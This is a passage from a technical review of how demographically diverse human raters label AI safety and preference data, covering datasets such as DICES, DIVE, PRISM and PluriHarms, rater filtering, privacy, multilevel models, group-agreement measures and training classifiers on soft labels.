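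Each rater judged only about 50 images, which took an average of 37 minutes instead of 12 hours. The researchers distributed the images so that the raters in nearly every demographic cell together covered nearly the whole set. Each image received about 32 ratings on average, roughly one from each cell. One young Black woman's opinion of an image doesn't show what young Black women in general think of it, so researchers can use DIVE to identify a group's tendencies only across many images.

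DIVE's raters also had more ways to express a judgement. They scored how harmful an image was to them personally and how harmful others would find it, each on a scale from 0 to 4, and could add comments. The average scores were about 1.0 for harm to themselves and 1.3 for harm to others. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a chance-corrected statistic. A yes-or-no question about harm would have mixed the two judgements, and some of the disagreement would have come from raters answering different questions.

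Rastogi and colleagues also report that raters trained in safety policy missed many images, especially biased ones, that the diverse raters found harmful. Their selection of images exaggerates this, because they favoured images on which the policy raters had been split, then images that few policy raters had called unsafe. A majority of the policy raters had called about 53% of the images in the original collection unsafe, compared with 24% of those in DIVE. For 366 of DIVE's 1,000 images, none of the five policy raters had done so. The concentration of misses in biased images is more informative, though the selection could also have affected some categories more than others.

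*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of the same name that concentrates on requests likely to divide people. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, ranging from fully benign (level 0) to clearly harmful (level 1). An algorithm then chose 150 of these 62,612 versions, covering many kinds of harm and drawing nearly two thirds from levels 0.4 to 0.6. One hundred American raters each scored all 150 from 0 to 100, which produced 15,000 ratings.

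The selection used a model's estimate of harm, on the assumption that people would disagree most about prompts in the middle of the scale. The human ratings largely support this assumption. They rose with the assigned levels (rank correlation 0.59), and disagreement was greatest between levels 0.4 and 0.8. One of the most divisive prompts asked which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The raters also completed questionnaires on their moral views, values, empathy and familiarity with AI, so researchers can look for explanations of disagreement beyond age, race and gender.

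The remaining two datasets record which responses people like, the kind of data developers use in preference tuning. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held up to six conversations on subjects they chose, including ones that mattered to them and ones that would divide their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message in each conversation, and the participant scored each answer on a slider.

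The ranking of the models depended on whom the researchers asked. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of giving the answer a participant liked best among those shown. Kirk and colleagues add that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so small regional differences deserve little weight.

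PRISM shows what people choose to discuss, but usually only one person rated each answer. A Kenyan participant and a Polish one may therefore prefer different models only because they asked different questions. Some participants happened to ask nearly the same thing (seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists), and Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed in such cases. In DICES, a hundred people rated each conversation, but they did not choose the topics.

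*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) combined the approaches in Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters compared responses to set prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

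Zhang and colleagues also found that recruiting more people cannot solve one problem: raters can only choose between the responses on offer, and current models' responses tend to resemble each other. If every reply to a grieving user is secular, the data will never show that some users wanted a religious one. Zhang and colleagues sorted responses by two contrasts from international values surveys: secular against traditional, and self-expression against economic and physical security. When models wrote four replies independently, on average only 15% of sets included a traditional one. When models wrote all four in response to a single instruction to reflect diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The team used the second method for Community Alignment.

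Their evidence that people want this variety comes from a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the range of values that 21 models expressed in English. The exact figure is uncertain because each person's position rests on at most about 14 relevant choices, so some of the spread between people is chance, and because the analysis left out cases in which people picked the ordinary model response. But chance would not explain why the models all lean the same way while people's preferences centre on the middle.

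| Dataset | Items | Raters | Ratings per item | Where the raters live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 104 after filtering | 104 | United States |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 before filtering | 60–70 | United States, India |
| DIVE | 1,000 prompts with images | 637 after filtering | about 32 | United States, United Kingdom |
| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 after filtering | 100 | United States |
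| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | usually 1 | many countries |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | five countries |

### Careless or sincere?

Like CrowdTruth, most of these projects discard raters who behave unusually and so risk losing sincere ones. Someone who marks all 350 DICES conversations "safe" may be rushing, or may believe that a chatbot's words can't do harm.

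In DIVE, a check on the quality of raters' work came close to testing their opinions. Rastogi and colleagues flagged raters for several reasons, including selecting "Not harmful" more than 35 times. But the majority of policy raters had called only 24% of these images unsafe, so someone who always agreed with that majority would choose "Not harmful" for about 38 images in 50 and be flagged. Another reason was writing fewer than two comments, although comments were mostly optional. Reviewers then checked flagged raters manually and could keep those whose answers looked thoughtful. Even so, raters who saw little harm faced a review that those who saw a lot of harm could avoid.

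The attention checks in PluriHarms are better in this respect, because anyone who is reading can pass them, whatever they think about harm. At three random points, raters had to follow an instruction to give a score within a certain range, such as 40 to 60. Li and colleagues excluded the eight of 108 participants who failed a check. But three checks will miss people whose attention wandered at other times.

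In DICES-350, the filter removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. The numbers are small, and the men may have been less careful, in which case keeping those removed would have created a false difference between men and women. But if some of them were sincere raters who saw little harm, removing them would make men and women look more alike than they are. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error and poor task design.

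One safeguard is to publish the flagged raters' data with the flags attached. The 43,050 rows that Aroyo and colleagues report for DICES-350 include all 123 raters, and Rastogi and colleagues also kept flagged raters in their dataset. Anyone who finds a difference between groups can therefore check whether it holds when the flagged raters are included. This check should be routine, because a safety policy shouldn't be based on a result that depends on excluding 19 raters.

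### Panels and populations

DIVE, PluriHarms and PRISM all recruited through Prolific, an online service where people sign up for paid studies. Its members differ from the general population at least in having the time and willingness to do online studies. DIVE narrowed the pool further by requiring raters to live in the United States or the United Kingdom, speak fluent English, have at least a technical or community college education, have a record of approved work, and have opted in to studies with harmful content. The opt-in requirement is humane, but it probably excludes many of the people whom harmful images would upset most.

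Quotas do not remove these differences. A pool can include the right number of older women, but those women may be unusually comfortable online. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised models, calls these samples "census-representative". That is true only for those three characteristics, and even there Kirk and colleagues found some skew, which they partly corrected. Zhang and colleagues count only 473 people in the balanced part of PRISM. They call the corresponding part of their dataset (2,215 of its 3,603 raters) "balanced" and reserve "representative" for their survey, which the polling firm YouGov also matched on education and region.

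Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM through 33 country-specific studies so that Prolific's many European and North American members would not dominate the sample. PRISM's participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all speak English. A Brazilian who chats with an AI model in English for a British research study may not be a typical Brazilian user.

Datasets with equal groups of raters, such as DICES and DIVE, serve a different purpose from those with census quotas, and their averages are easy to misread. Suppose that 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population finds a reply unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else. In the whole population, 35% find it unsafe. In a pool where that group supplies a quarter of the raters, 42.5% do. Both figures are correct, but only the first estimates public opinion. To get that estimate from a dataset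 with equal groups, a developer has to weight each group by its share of the population.

Under census quotas, small groups hardly affect the average, which can be a problem. Kirk and colleagues simulated different sets of people choosing one model for everybody. Letting 100 White Americans choose seemed to produce slightly better ratings across the US sample than letting a representative sample of 100 Americans choose, but non-White participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-White panel.

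### What a category hides

To get enough raters in each demographic group, researchers have to sort people into a few broad categories. DIVE's "EastAsian" raters include people whom Prolific lists as Middle Eastern, and its "SouthAsian" raters include Southeast Asians. The DICES survey offered "East or South-East Asian" and "Indian subcontinent" as separate answers, but the dataset has a single Asian category. If an Iranian and a Korean rater react to an image in opposite ways, the average for their shared category may show no reaction.

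Categories from one country can also fit another badly. DICES-990 applies American racial categories to all its raters, and lists 53 as Asian and 66 as multiracial. Since 93 raters were in India, at least 40 of them must fall outside the Asian category. The dataset does not group raters by religion, caste, region or language within India, though these differences might matter a great deal when judging an insult.

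Recruiting raters from more specific demographic groups helps only if the analysis keeps those groups separate. Li and colleagues recorded race and ethnicity, but because most of their raters were White, they coded everyone as either White or other. Their analysis therefore cannot detect a difference between Black and Asian raters. Rastogi and colleagues compared narrower groups and found that some, such as young Black raters, were more cohesive than the broader groups they belong to.

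An alternative is to let people describe themselves. PRISM's participants stated their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers then sorted the answers into broader categories. Others can sort the same answers differently, but detailed self-descriptions also make participants much easier to identify.

### Privacy

Raters can be identifiable even after their names are removed. DICES-350 groups its 104 raters by two genders, five racial or ethnic groups and three age groups, which gives 30 possible combinations and an average of three to four people in each. Some raters may be the only person in their combination. Anyone who knows that a colleague took part might find the matching row and read that colleague's judgements on hundreds of conversations, many of them about race and politics. DIVE has about 21 people per combination, so the same three details are much less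 likely to identify a rater.

The personal details that make these datasets useful also increase the risk to raters' privacy. PluriHarms links ten demographic characteristics and 21 psychological measures to each of its 100 raters, and few people will have the same full profile. Li and colleagues collected no names, but warn that others could misuse their findings to profile or stereotype people. PRISM includes participants' descriptions of their values in their own words, and whole conversations on sensitive subjects. Kirk and colleagues replaced identities with codes and searched for personal details. They also forbid users of the dataset to identify participants, but say that privacy risks remain.

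Raters may also misunderstand what they are consenting to. The DICES consent form allowed Google to publish "de-identified" data and keep them indefinitely, but promised that personal information would be deleted on request. The demographic survey told raters that their answers would "only be shared in the aggregate with the Google, and potentially as part of" a publication or data release. A rater could easily have taken this to mean that only group totals would be published, but the released data include each person's gender, race and age alongside their ratings. Every question had a "prefer not to answer" option, which protects people better than any later promise but leaves gaps in the data.

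### The cost of another group

Crossing demographic characteristics multiplies the number of groups. In DICES-350, three age groups and four ethnic groups made 12 cells, and ten people per cell came to 120 raters. Splitting each cell by gender would have required 240 raters, and adding three levels of education would have required 720. If everyone still rated every conversation, each new rater would also add nearly 12 hours of work. At the median pace, the 123 original raters worked about 1,400 hours in total, compared with the 58 hours needed for five raters per conversation.

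Giving each person fewer items, as DIVE does, keeps the task bearable but doesn't change the number of ratings required:

ratings = items × groups × ratings per group for each item

DIVE's raters received $22.50 for about 50 images, or 45 cents per image. At that rate, one rating from each of 30 groups for 1,000 images costs about $13,500, before platform fees and pay for raters whom the researchers later exclude. Ten ratings from each group, enough to estimate roughly what the group thinks of an image, would cost about $135,000. With a fixed budget, a developer who adds a group must accept fewer ratings from each group or fewer items. Aroyo and colleagues left open how many raters are needed per conversation and whether a smaller pool could capture most of the same differences.

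## What explains disagreement between raters

A developer who wants more varied judgements can recruit from more demographic groups, recruit more people from the same groups, or spend the money on testing the instructions. The best choice depends on why raters disagree. If women and men judge chatbot replies very differently, the pool needs both. If people differ mainly as individuals, the size of the pool matters more than its demographic mix. If raters have understood the question differently, the developer should clarify it before recruiting anyone else.

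### How a multilevel model divides the spread

Suppose one strict woman judges 350 conversations. Her verdicts are not 350 separate pieces of evidence about women, because her strictness affects all of them. A multilevel model deals with this by giving every rater and every conversation its own adjustment. It treats each verdict as the result of a hidden score:

score = overall level + conversation + rater + group + combination of groups + leftover

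The higher the score, the more likely the verdict is "unsafe". Suppose the overall level means that an average rater calls an average conversation unsafe 31% of the time. The adjustment for a nastier conversation might raise that to 62%, and the adjustment for a strict rater might then raise it to 76%. Belonging to a certain age group might add another three percentage points. The combination term captures what researchers call intersectionality, where two characteristics together have an effect that neither explains alone. For example, women might report more problems than men in one ethnic group and fewer in another.

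The model estimates all the adjustments at once. It pulls adjustments based on few ratings towards the average, so one unusual rating doesn't make someone look like an extreme rater.

### What 1,340 conversations showed

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted such models to 101,286 overall verdicts from 252 raters in the two DICES collections combined. Their opening example is a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of racist violence is an obvious explanation for the gap, but one conversation can't show how much race matters across the dataset.

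The paper's simplest model adjusts only for conversations and raters. Conversations account for about 32% of the variation in its hidden score, and stable differences between raters account for almost as much, at 28%. The remaining 40% is unexplained. These shares assume that the paper's tables list standard deviations in exponentiated form, which fits the 59% it reports for conversations and raters together.

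The unexplained 40% includes both raters' particular reactions to particular conversations and their lapses of attention. Chew and colleagues recommend multilevel models for labelling data in general, but point out that only some datasets allow researchers to separate the two. A multilevel model can't separate them if each person judges each conversation only once.

Homan and colleagues then added race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. (Raters judged 990 of the conversations in two phases, and the other 350 in a third.) These predictors account for 28% of the variation by themselves and 30% with combinations, but both figures include the effect of phase, which isn't a characteristic of the raters. If demographics explained much of why raters differ, including them in the model should shrink the unexplained differences between raters. The standard deviation of these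 differences on the hidden scale changes little, from 0.85 without demographics to 0.90 with them and 0.81 with combinations as well. The comparison is rough, since the larger models probably leave out the 44 raters who did not report their race.

Age had the clearest demographic effect, with younger raters calling more conversations unsafe. (One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the paper's estimates and discussion both support it.) East Asian women reported fewer problems than East Asian men, whereas White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups.

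Several of the other effects are much less certain than the paper's language suggests. The paper describes Indigenous raters with a high school education or less as "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to report unsafe content. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which is consistent with no difference, and there were only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels. The interval for the extra effect of being a South Asian woman is also consistent with no effect.

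In one of the largest effects, the estimated chance that a South Asian rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 11% in the first phase to 63% in the third, compared with a rise from 7% to 13% for White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of colour may be more sensitive to unsafe content, which was more common in the third phase. A simpler explanation for part of the rise may be a change in which South Asian people were rating. The first phase had raters in India and the United States, the third had raters only in the United States, and the model has no term for country.

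### The same people, four months later

Researchers can find out how much of the unexplained variation is noise by asking the same people again. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) describes the first two phases of this data collection, which were four months apart. In each phase, 96 raters answered 24 safety questions and one about comprehensibility, with 40 raters for each of the 990 conversations. Most raters in the second phase were new, but 19 had also taken part in the first.

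Eleven of the 19 raters changed at least ten answers the second time, and one changed 3,199. If that person judged all 990 conversations in both phases, this was 13% of their answers, and if they judged fewer, the share was higher. The other eight changed fewer than ten answers each. They may have had firm views, but a rater who ticked "safe" every time would also be consistent.

Some disagreement between raters must therefore arise because the same person would rate an item differently on another day. Nineteen raters are too few to estimate how much. Having raters repeat some items would add little to the cost of any labelling project, and would let a developer estimate how much of the disagreement can't be explained by who was recruited.

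Some conversations also divide people more than others. In the second phase, about a quarter of them received between 15 and 25 votes on each side.

Agreement also varied between groups. Two US raters differed on average on about one of the 24 safety questions per conversation, and two Indian raters on more than two (figures converted from the paper's distance measure). Two women differed on 1.3 questions and two men on 2.1, and Aroyo and colleagues conclude that men and women rated differently. Most of this gap comes from India, especially from the men in the smaller of two recruitment pools, who differed on 4.4 questions. In the United States, men agreed with each other almost as closely as women did. The smaller pool had only 12 Indian raters, men and women combined, so a few unusual or careless people could have produced much of the apparent difference between men and women.

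### Agreement within and between groups

A multilevel model mainly shows whether one group is stricter than another. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. It divides agreement within the group (usually measured with Krippendorff's alpha) by agreement between members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that the group has something of a shared view. If the ratio is below 1, members agree more with outsiders than with each other, so the category may combine smaller groups with different views.

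Small groups can have high or low ratios by chance. GRASP checks for this by repeatedly shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters, without changing their ratings, and recalculating the ratio each time. If very few of the shuffled ratios are as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

For the 104 raters of DICES-350, the results include:

| Group | People | Agreement within group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
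|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latino raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age alone had a significant ratio. This is consistent with the age effect that Homan and colleagues found, because young people can be stricter on average and still disagree with each other about which conversations are unsafe.

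The last five ratios in the table pass the basic test, but only the one for White men still passes after a correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues trace this difference, the best supported in the dataset, to a strong preference for "safe" among the nine White men. These men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole pool.

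Still, some groups probably do share a view, though there is too little data to be sure which ones. Of the 60 values tested across 20 groups and combinations, the test marked 17, and it would mark only about six by chance.

The agreement scores behind the ratios are low, and they are more informative than the ratios themselves. Even Latina women, the most cohesive group, reached an alpha of only 0.238. Two members of the same group disagree nearly as much as two people from different groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha exaggerates disagreement when "safe" is by far the most common answer, but this should affect agreement within and between groups similarly.

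Group differences were clearer in the second dataset, D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged how offensive social media posts were. In six of eight world regions, raters agreed significantly more with people from their own region than with others. The exceptions were the regions around India and China. The ratio of agreement within the region to agreement with others was 1.31 in North America and 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa. The highest ratio for any group, 2.23, was for people over 50 in the region around China, but it comes from dividing 0.137 by 0.061, and dividing by a number close to zero can make a modest difference look huge.

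Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest recruiting raters for whichever characteristic contains the group with the highest ratio. By this standard, race combined with gender matters most for chatbot safety, and age matters much less. The rule tends to favour characteristics that split raters into more groups, since the highest of ten noisy ratios will usually be larger than the highest of two.

### Reliable averages, unpredictable people

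A difference between groups can be real, and important, while saying very little about any one member. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people judge the same reply:

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 550 | 450 |
| Group B | 450 | 550 |

The gap of ten percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so another survey would almost certainly find it again. If a million people from each group saw the reply, about 100,000 more in group A would think it unsafe, and a company should care about that. But group membership explains only 1% of the variation in answers. Someone guessing one person's answer would be right half the time without knowing that person's group, and only 55% of the time if they knew it.

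The lynching conversation is a much stronger case, but even there, someone who guessed that every Black rater had said "unsafe" and every White rater had not would be right about only two thirds of them.

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps a model that already learns from each person's own ratings. In data from 5,002 Americans who rated the toxicity of comments, the raters' real gender, age, education or sexual orientation helped no more than randomly assigned groups. They did not test race.

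Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in ratings such characteristics explain in ten datasets, on subjects including toxicity, politeness and irony. All ten recorded raters' basic demographics, and some also recorded their attitudes or habits. These "persona variables" explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. For politeness in emails they explained 1.4%, while differences between the emails explained 44%. In every dataset, persona variables and differences between the rated items together left roughly a quarter or more of the variation unexplained.

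For comparison, Hu and Collier report that persona variables explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted for president in 2012. The comparison is a little unfair because every voter answered the same question, whereas the raters judged hundreds or thousands of different texts, and the analysis looked for groups that gave higher or lower ratings across all of them. If women find sexist jokes more offensive than men do, but find swearing less offensive, the two effects can cancel out, making gender seem irrelevant. *Who and What?* (2026) proposes a better test, which combines up to 19 rater characteristics with more than 300 text features and looks for groups that differ only on certain texts.

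Newer work on safety data also finds real but small demographic effects. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fitted multilevel models to several datasets. Demographic information improved the fit in all but two, but reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 5.25% on average. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely language models match human judgements of offensive language. Across about 220,000 ratings, text difficulty, rater sensitivity and agreement within a group mattered more than demographics alone.

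Personal characteristics can explain much more in other tasks. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, the content of the news explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly people reacted. Adding a wide range of personal information raised this to 28.6%, close to the 31.7% explained by adjusting for each person separately. The right questions can therefore reveal much about why people differ. But temperament may affect how strongly people react to news more than it affects whether they think a chatbot's reply is unsafe.

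### The wording of the question

Instructions can change ratings far more than most of these group differences do. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement about hateful posts. A developer who saw only the ratings made without guidelines might have concluded that people's views differ deeply and recruited hundreds more raters.

The wording of a question can also change how far apart two groups appear to be. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), as in DIVE, raters gave AI-generated images higher scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. The difference between the two scores was significantly larger among White raters than among other raters. Since White raters also saw less harm overall, the groups look further apart when asked "Does this harm you?" than when asked "Does this harm others?". A developer has to decide which question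 matters for the product, because neither gives the true difference between the groups.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined a test in which physicians check chatbots' health answers against written criteria. The physicians disagreed about 23% of the time. The criterion they were applying explained 16% of the variation in whether answers passed, but only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed. The disagreement was spread across the criteria, so fixing the few worst-worded ones would leave most of it in place.

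### The rules raters seem to apply

A demographic model can show that older raters are more lenient without showing what they are lenient about. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to recover this from the ratings alone. Their Annotator Policy Models describe each rater by a short rule, which an algorithm finds in three steps:

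1. A language model helps to draw up a list of concepts relevant to safety. For DICES, these include what the user and chatbot do, such as asking a follow-up question.
2. Another language model marks which concepts appear in each conversation.
3. The algorithm looks for combinations of concepts that reproduce one rater's verdicts, in the form "unsafe if A and B, or if C and D". Everything else counts as safe.

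The researchers then compare each rater's rule with one fitted to the expert labels. If a combination appears only in the rater's rule, the rater may judge conversations with that combination differently than the experts do.

They first tried the method on language models acting as raters. They told one version of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the rules reflected the difference. On labels from five ordinary language models, the method correctly predicted 71% to 83% of new verdicts. These results are encouraging, but they give little evidence of how well a rule describes the judgements of a person who has rated 350 conversations and may have been tired toward the end.

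Oesterling and colleagues found that raters in DICES disagreed with the experts in three ways. Some called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting the user's statement. A third group disliked follow-up questions about harmful topics, which might encourage the user to continue. The experts accepted all three kinds of reply.

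Knowing why raters disagree is more useful to a developer than a list of demographic differences. If raters are judging the wrong part of the conversation, the developer should rewrite the instructions. If they object to evasive replies, the company has to decide whether evasion is acceptable, and recruiting raters from another ethnic group will not settle that. A rule describing what raters object to can also group people who have little in common demographically.

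The rules don't show why raters apply them, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. The line between mistakes and opinions is therefore less clear than the researchers' examples suggest. A rater who marks a conversation unsafe whenever the user is abusive may have misread the task, or may believe that a chatbot should not respond to abuse with friendly small talk, and the ratings would be the same either way. Showing raters their inferred rule and asking whether they agree with it would help distinguish the two.

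Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority verdicts of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before asking about Mount Everest. The rule for millennials marked this as unsafe, but the rule for older raters did not. In another conversation, raters with a college education objected to a suggestion to drink tea for a cough, but those with less education did not.

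These examples make the groups' views easier to picture, but they are weak evidence about the groups. A rule with three or four conditions may fit only one or two of the 350 conversations, and with hundreds of possible concepts the algorithm can nearly always find something that two groups don't share. The analysis also used all 123 original raters, apparently including the 19 who were removed from DICES for poor work, so some of the inferred policies may come from raters who weren't reading the conversations.

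### Choosing whom to recruit

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a broad pool of raters who all judge the same batches of items, then recruiting more narrowly for the characteristics that turn out to matter. This is sensible as long as the first stage also tests the instructions and has raters judge some items twice. Otherwise the developer may spend the rest of the budget recruiting for a group difference that clearer instructions would have removed.

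Homan and colleagues recommend large, demographically broad pools of raters. If money is short, they would have each person judge fewer items so that more people can judge each one. Raters of the same age and ethnicity still disagree about a great deal, so even a developer who doubts that demographic categories explain much has reason to follow this advice.

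## Training on the full spread of labels

When a developer has ten judgements of the same reply, the simplest way to use them all is to train the classifier on the soft label instead of the majority label and change nothing else.

### The loss for a hard and a soft label

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the target. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If p is the target's probability for each label and q is the model's, then

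loss = −Σ p(label) × ln q(label)

where the sum runs over all the labels. A hard label, such as a majority label, puts all of p on one label. The other terms then vanish, and the loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to that label.

Suppose six of ten raters call a response unsafe and four call it safe. A model that says "unsafe" with probability 0.99 has a loss of −ln 0.99 = 0.01 against the majority label. Against the soft label, its loss is

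0.6 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.01) = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61 = 1.85

Nearly all of this comes from the four raters whose answer the model considered almost impossible.

| Model's probability of "unsafe" | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With the majority label, the model can always reduce its loss by raising the probability it gives that label. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability q is 0.6, where the slope of the loss, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero. The loss there is still 0.67 because no single prediction can match all ten raters' labels. Subtracting this minimum from the loss leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities match the raters' shares exactly. Many experiments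 on soft labels score models by KL divergence, where lower is better.

A developer could also skip the shares and enter the response in the training data ten times, six times as "unsafe" and four times as "safe". The total loss is then

6 × (−ln q) + 4 × (−ln(1 − q)) = 10 × the soft-label loss

An ordinary classifier learns the same thing from this recipe, the simplest form of strong perspectivism, as from a soft label, because multiplying a loss by ten doesn't change where it is lowest. Responses with more ratings count for more, unless the developer corrects for this. Knowing who gave which rating matters only in other kinds of model, such as those with a separate output for each rater.

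### Ambiguous photographs

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment with soft labels. The researchers collected about 51 judgements for each of 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements.

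The researchers trained eight kinds of image network, once on the official labels and once on the share of people who chose each label. They then tested the networks on sets of pictures that were less and less like the training images. In the most distant set, ImageNet-Far, the correct label for a gazelle was "deer" and for a zebra "horse".

| Test images | Accuracy: official labels | Accuracy: human soft labels | Loss: official labels | Loss: human soft labels |
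|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels helped every network on every test set, and they helped more the further the pictures were from the training data. But on ImageNet-Far they raised accuracy by only two percentage points, recovering little of the roughly 33 points lost in moving to unfamiliar pictures. Cross-entropy improved much more, by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far, mainly because networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong. They were only slightly less confident when they were right.

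Few projects can afford 51 raters per item. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, used fewer raters and asked each for more information. Raters gave the most probable category and its probability, could add a second category with its own probability, and ticked any categories they considered impossible. About six raters labelled each of 1,000 images, mostly ones that had divided the CIFAR-10H raters. Networks trained on these labels performed about as well as networks trained on labels from 51 raters per image.

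The longer form needs fewer raters but takes more time in total. It took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single choice, so six raters using the longer form needed about 192 seconds in total, while 51 raters making a single choice needed about 92. A simpler form might save both raters and time. When Collins and colleagues kept only the two categories each rater thought most likely and treated them as equally probable, the networks did almost as well. They estimate that six raters could provide this information in a total of about 77 seconds per image, assuming every part of the form takes the same time to fill in.

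Peterson et al. and Collins et al. also tried training the network on one randomly drawn judgement at a time instead of the averaged label. This gives the same loss on average, but with more noise. The results were about as good as with averaged labels and sometimes slightly better, so a developer can store and use the separate ratings without getting worse results.

### Language under distribution shift

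Researchers call a difference between training and test data distribution shift. For language models the results are more mixed than for pictures. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, trained RoBERTa, a language model of modest size, on four tasks and tested it on data from a different source:

| Task | Training data | Test data |
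|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? | A small older collection | A different collection |
| Does a medical sentence state a cause? | 975 sentences | 1,126 sentences from health news and papers |
| What part of speech is each word? | A collection labelled by a crowd | Newspaper articles |
| Is a comment toxic? | Comments rated by selected identity groups | Other comments from the same collection, rated by the original crowd |

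On the first two tasks, models trained on soft labels from a crowd performed better than models trained on expert labels, although the results varied widely between runs. For part-of-speech tagging, training on expert labels alone worked best, which makes sense for a task governed by conventions.

The toxicity test is the closest to chatbot safety. Its training labels came from pools of raters selected as African American or LGBTQ, among others, while its test labels came from the general crowd that originally rated the comments. A model trained on the selected raters' majority vote scored almost 20 points lower on F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, here out of 100) than one trained on the original crowd's labels. Training on soft labels instead of the majority vote recovered much of the difference.

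This result may be weaker evidence for diverse labels than it looks. The model trained on the original crowd's labels had a clear advantage, because the same crowd supplied the test labels. If the selected raters had different standards, a model that learned those standards well would score lower as a result.

The kind of soft label also mattered. Plain vote shares did significantly worse on toxicity than labels from two statistical methods that estimate how reliable each rater is. Both methods assume that every comment has one true label, and their soft labels give the probability that each label is true. So the best soft labels on the most subjective of the four tasks came from methods that treat disagreement as error. The test scored models against a single label per comment, which favours such methods, but the result is still a problem for anyone who cites it in support of perspectivism.

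On the first two tasks the order reversed, with labels based on vote counts working well and the statistical methods doing badly. Wright and Augenstein therefore recommend combining several kinds of soft label. The combinations were rarely far from the best result, and the model's confidence was more consistently well calibrated. This is sensible advice because a developer can't tell in advance which kind will suit a new task, but it makes "train on the distribution" a less definite instruction than it sounds.

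### Better confidence without much better accuracy

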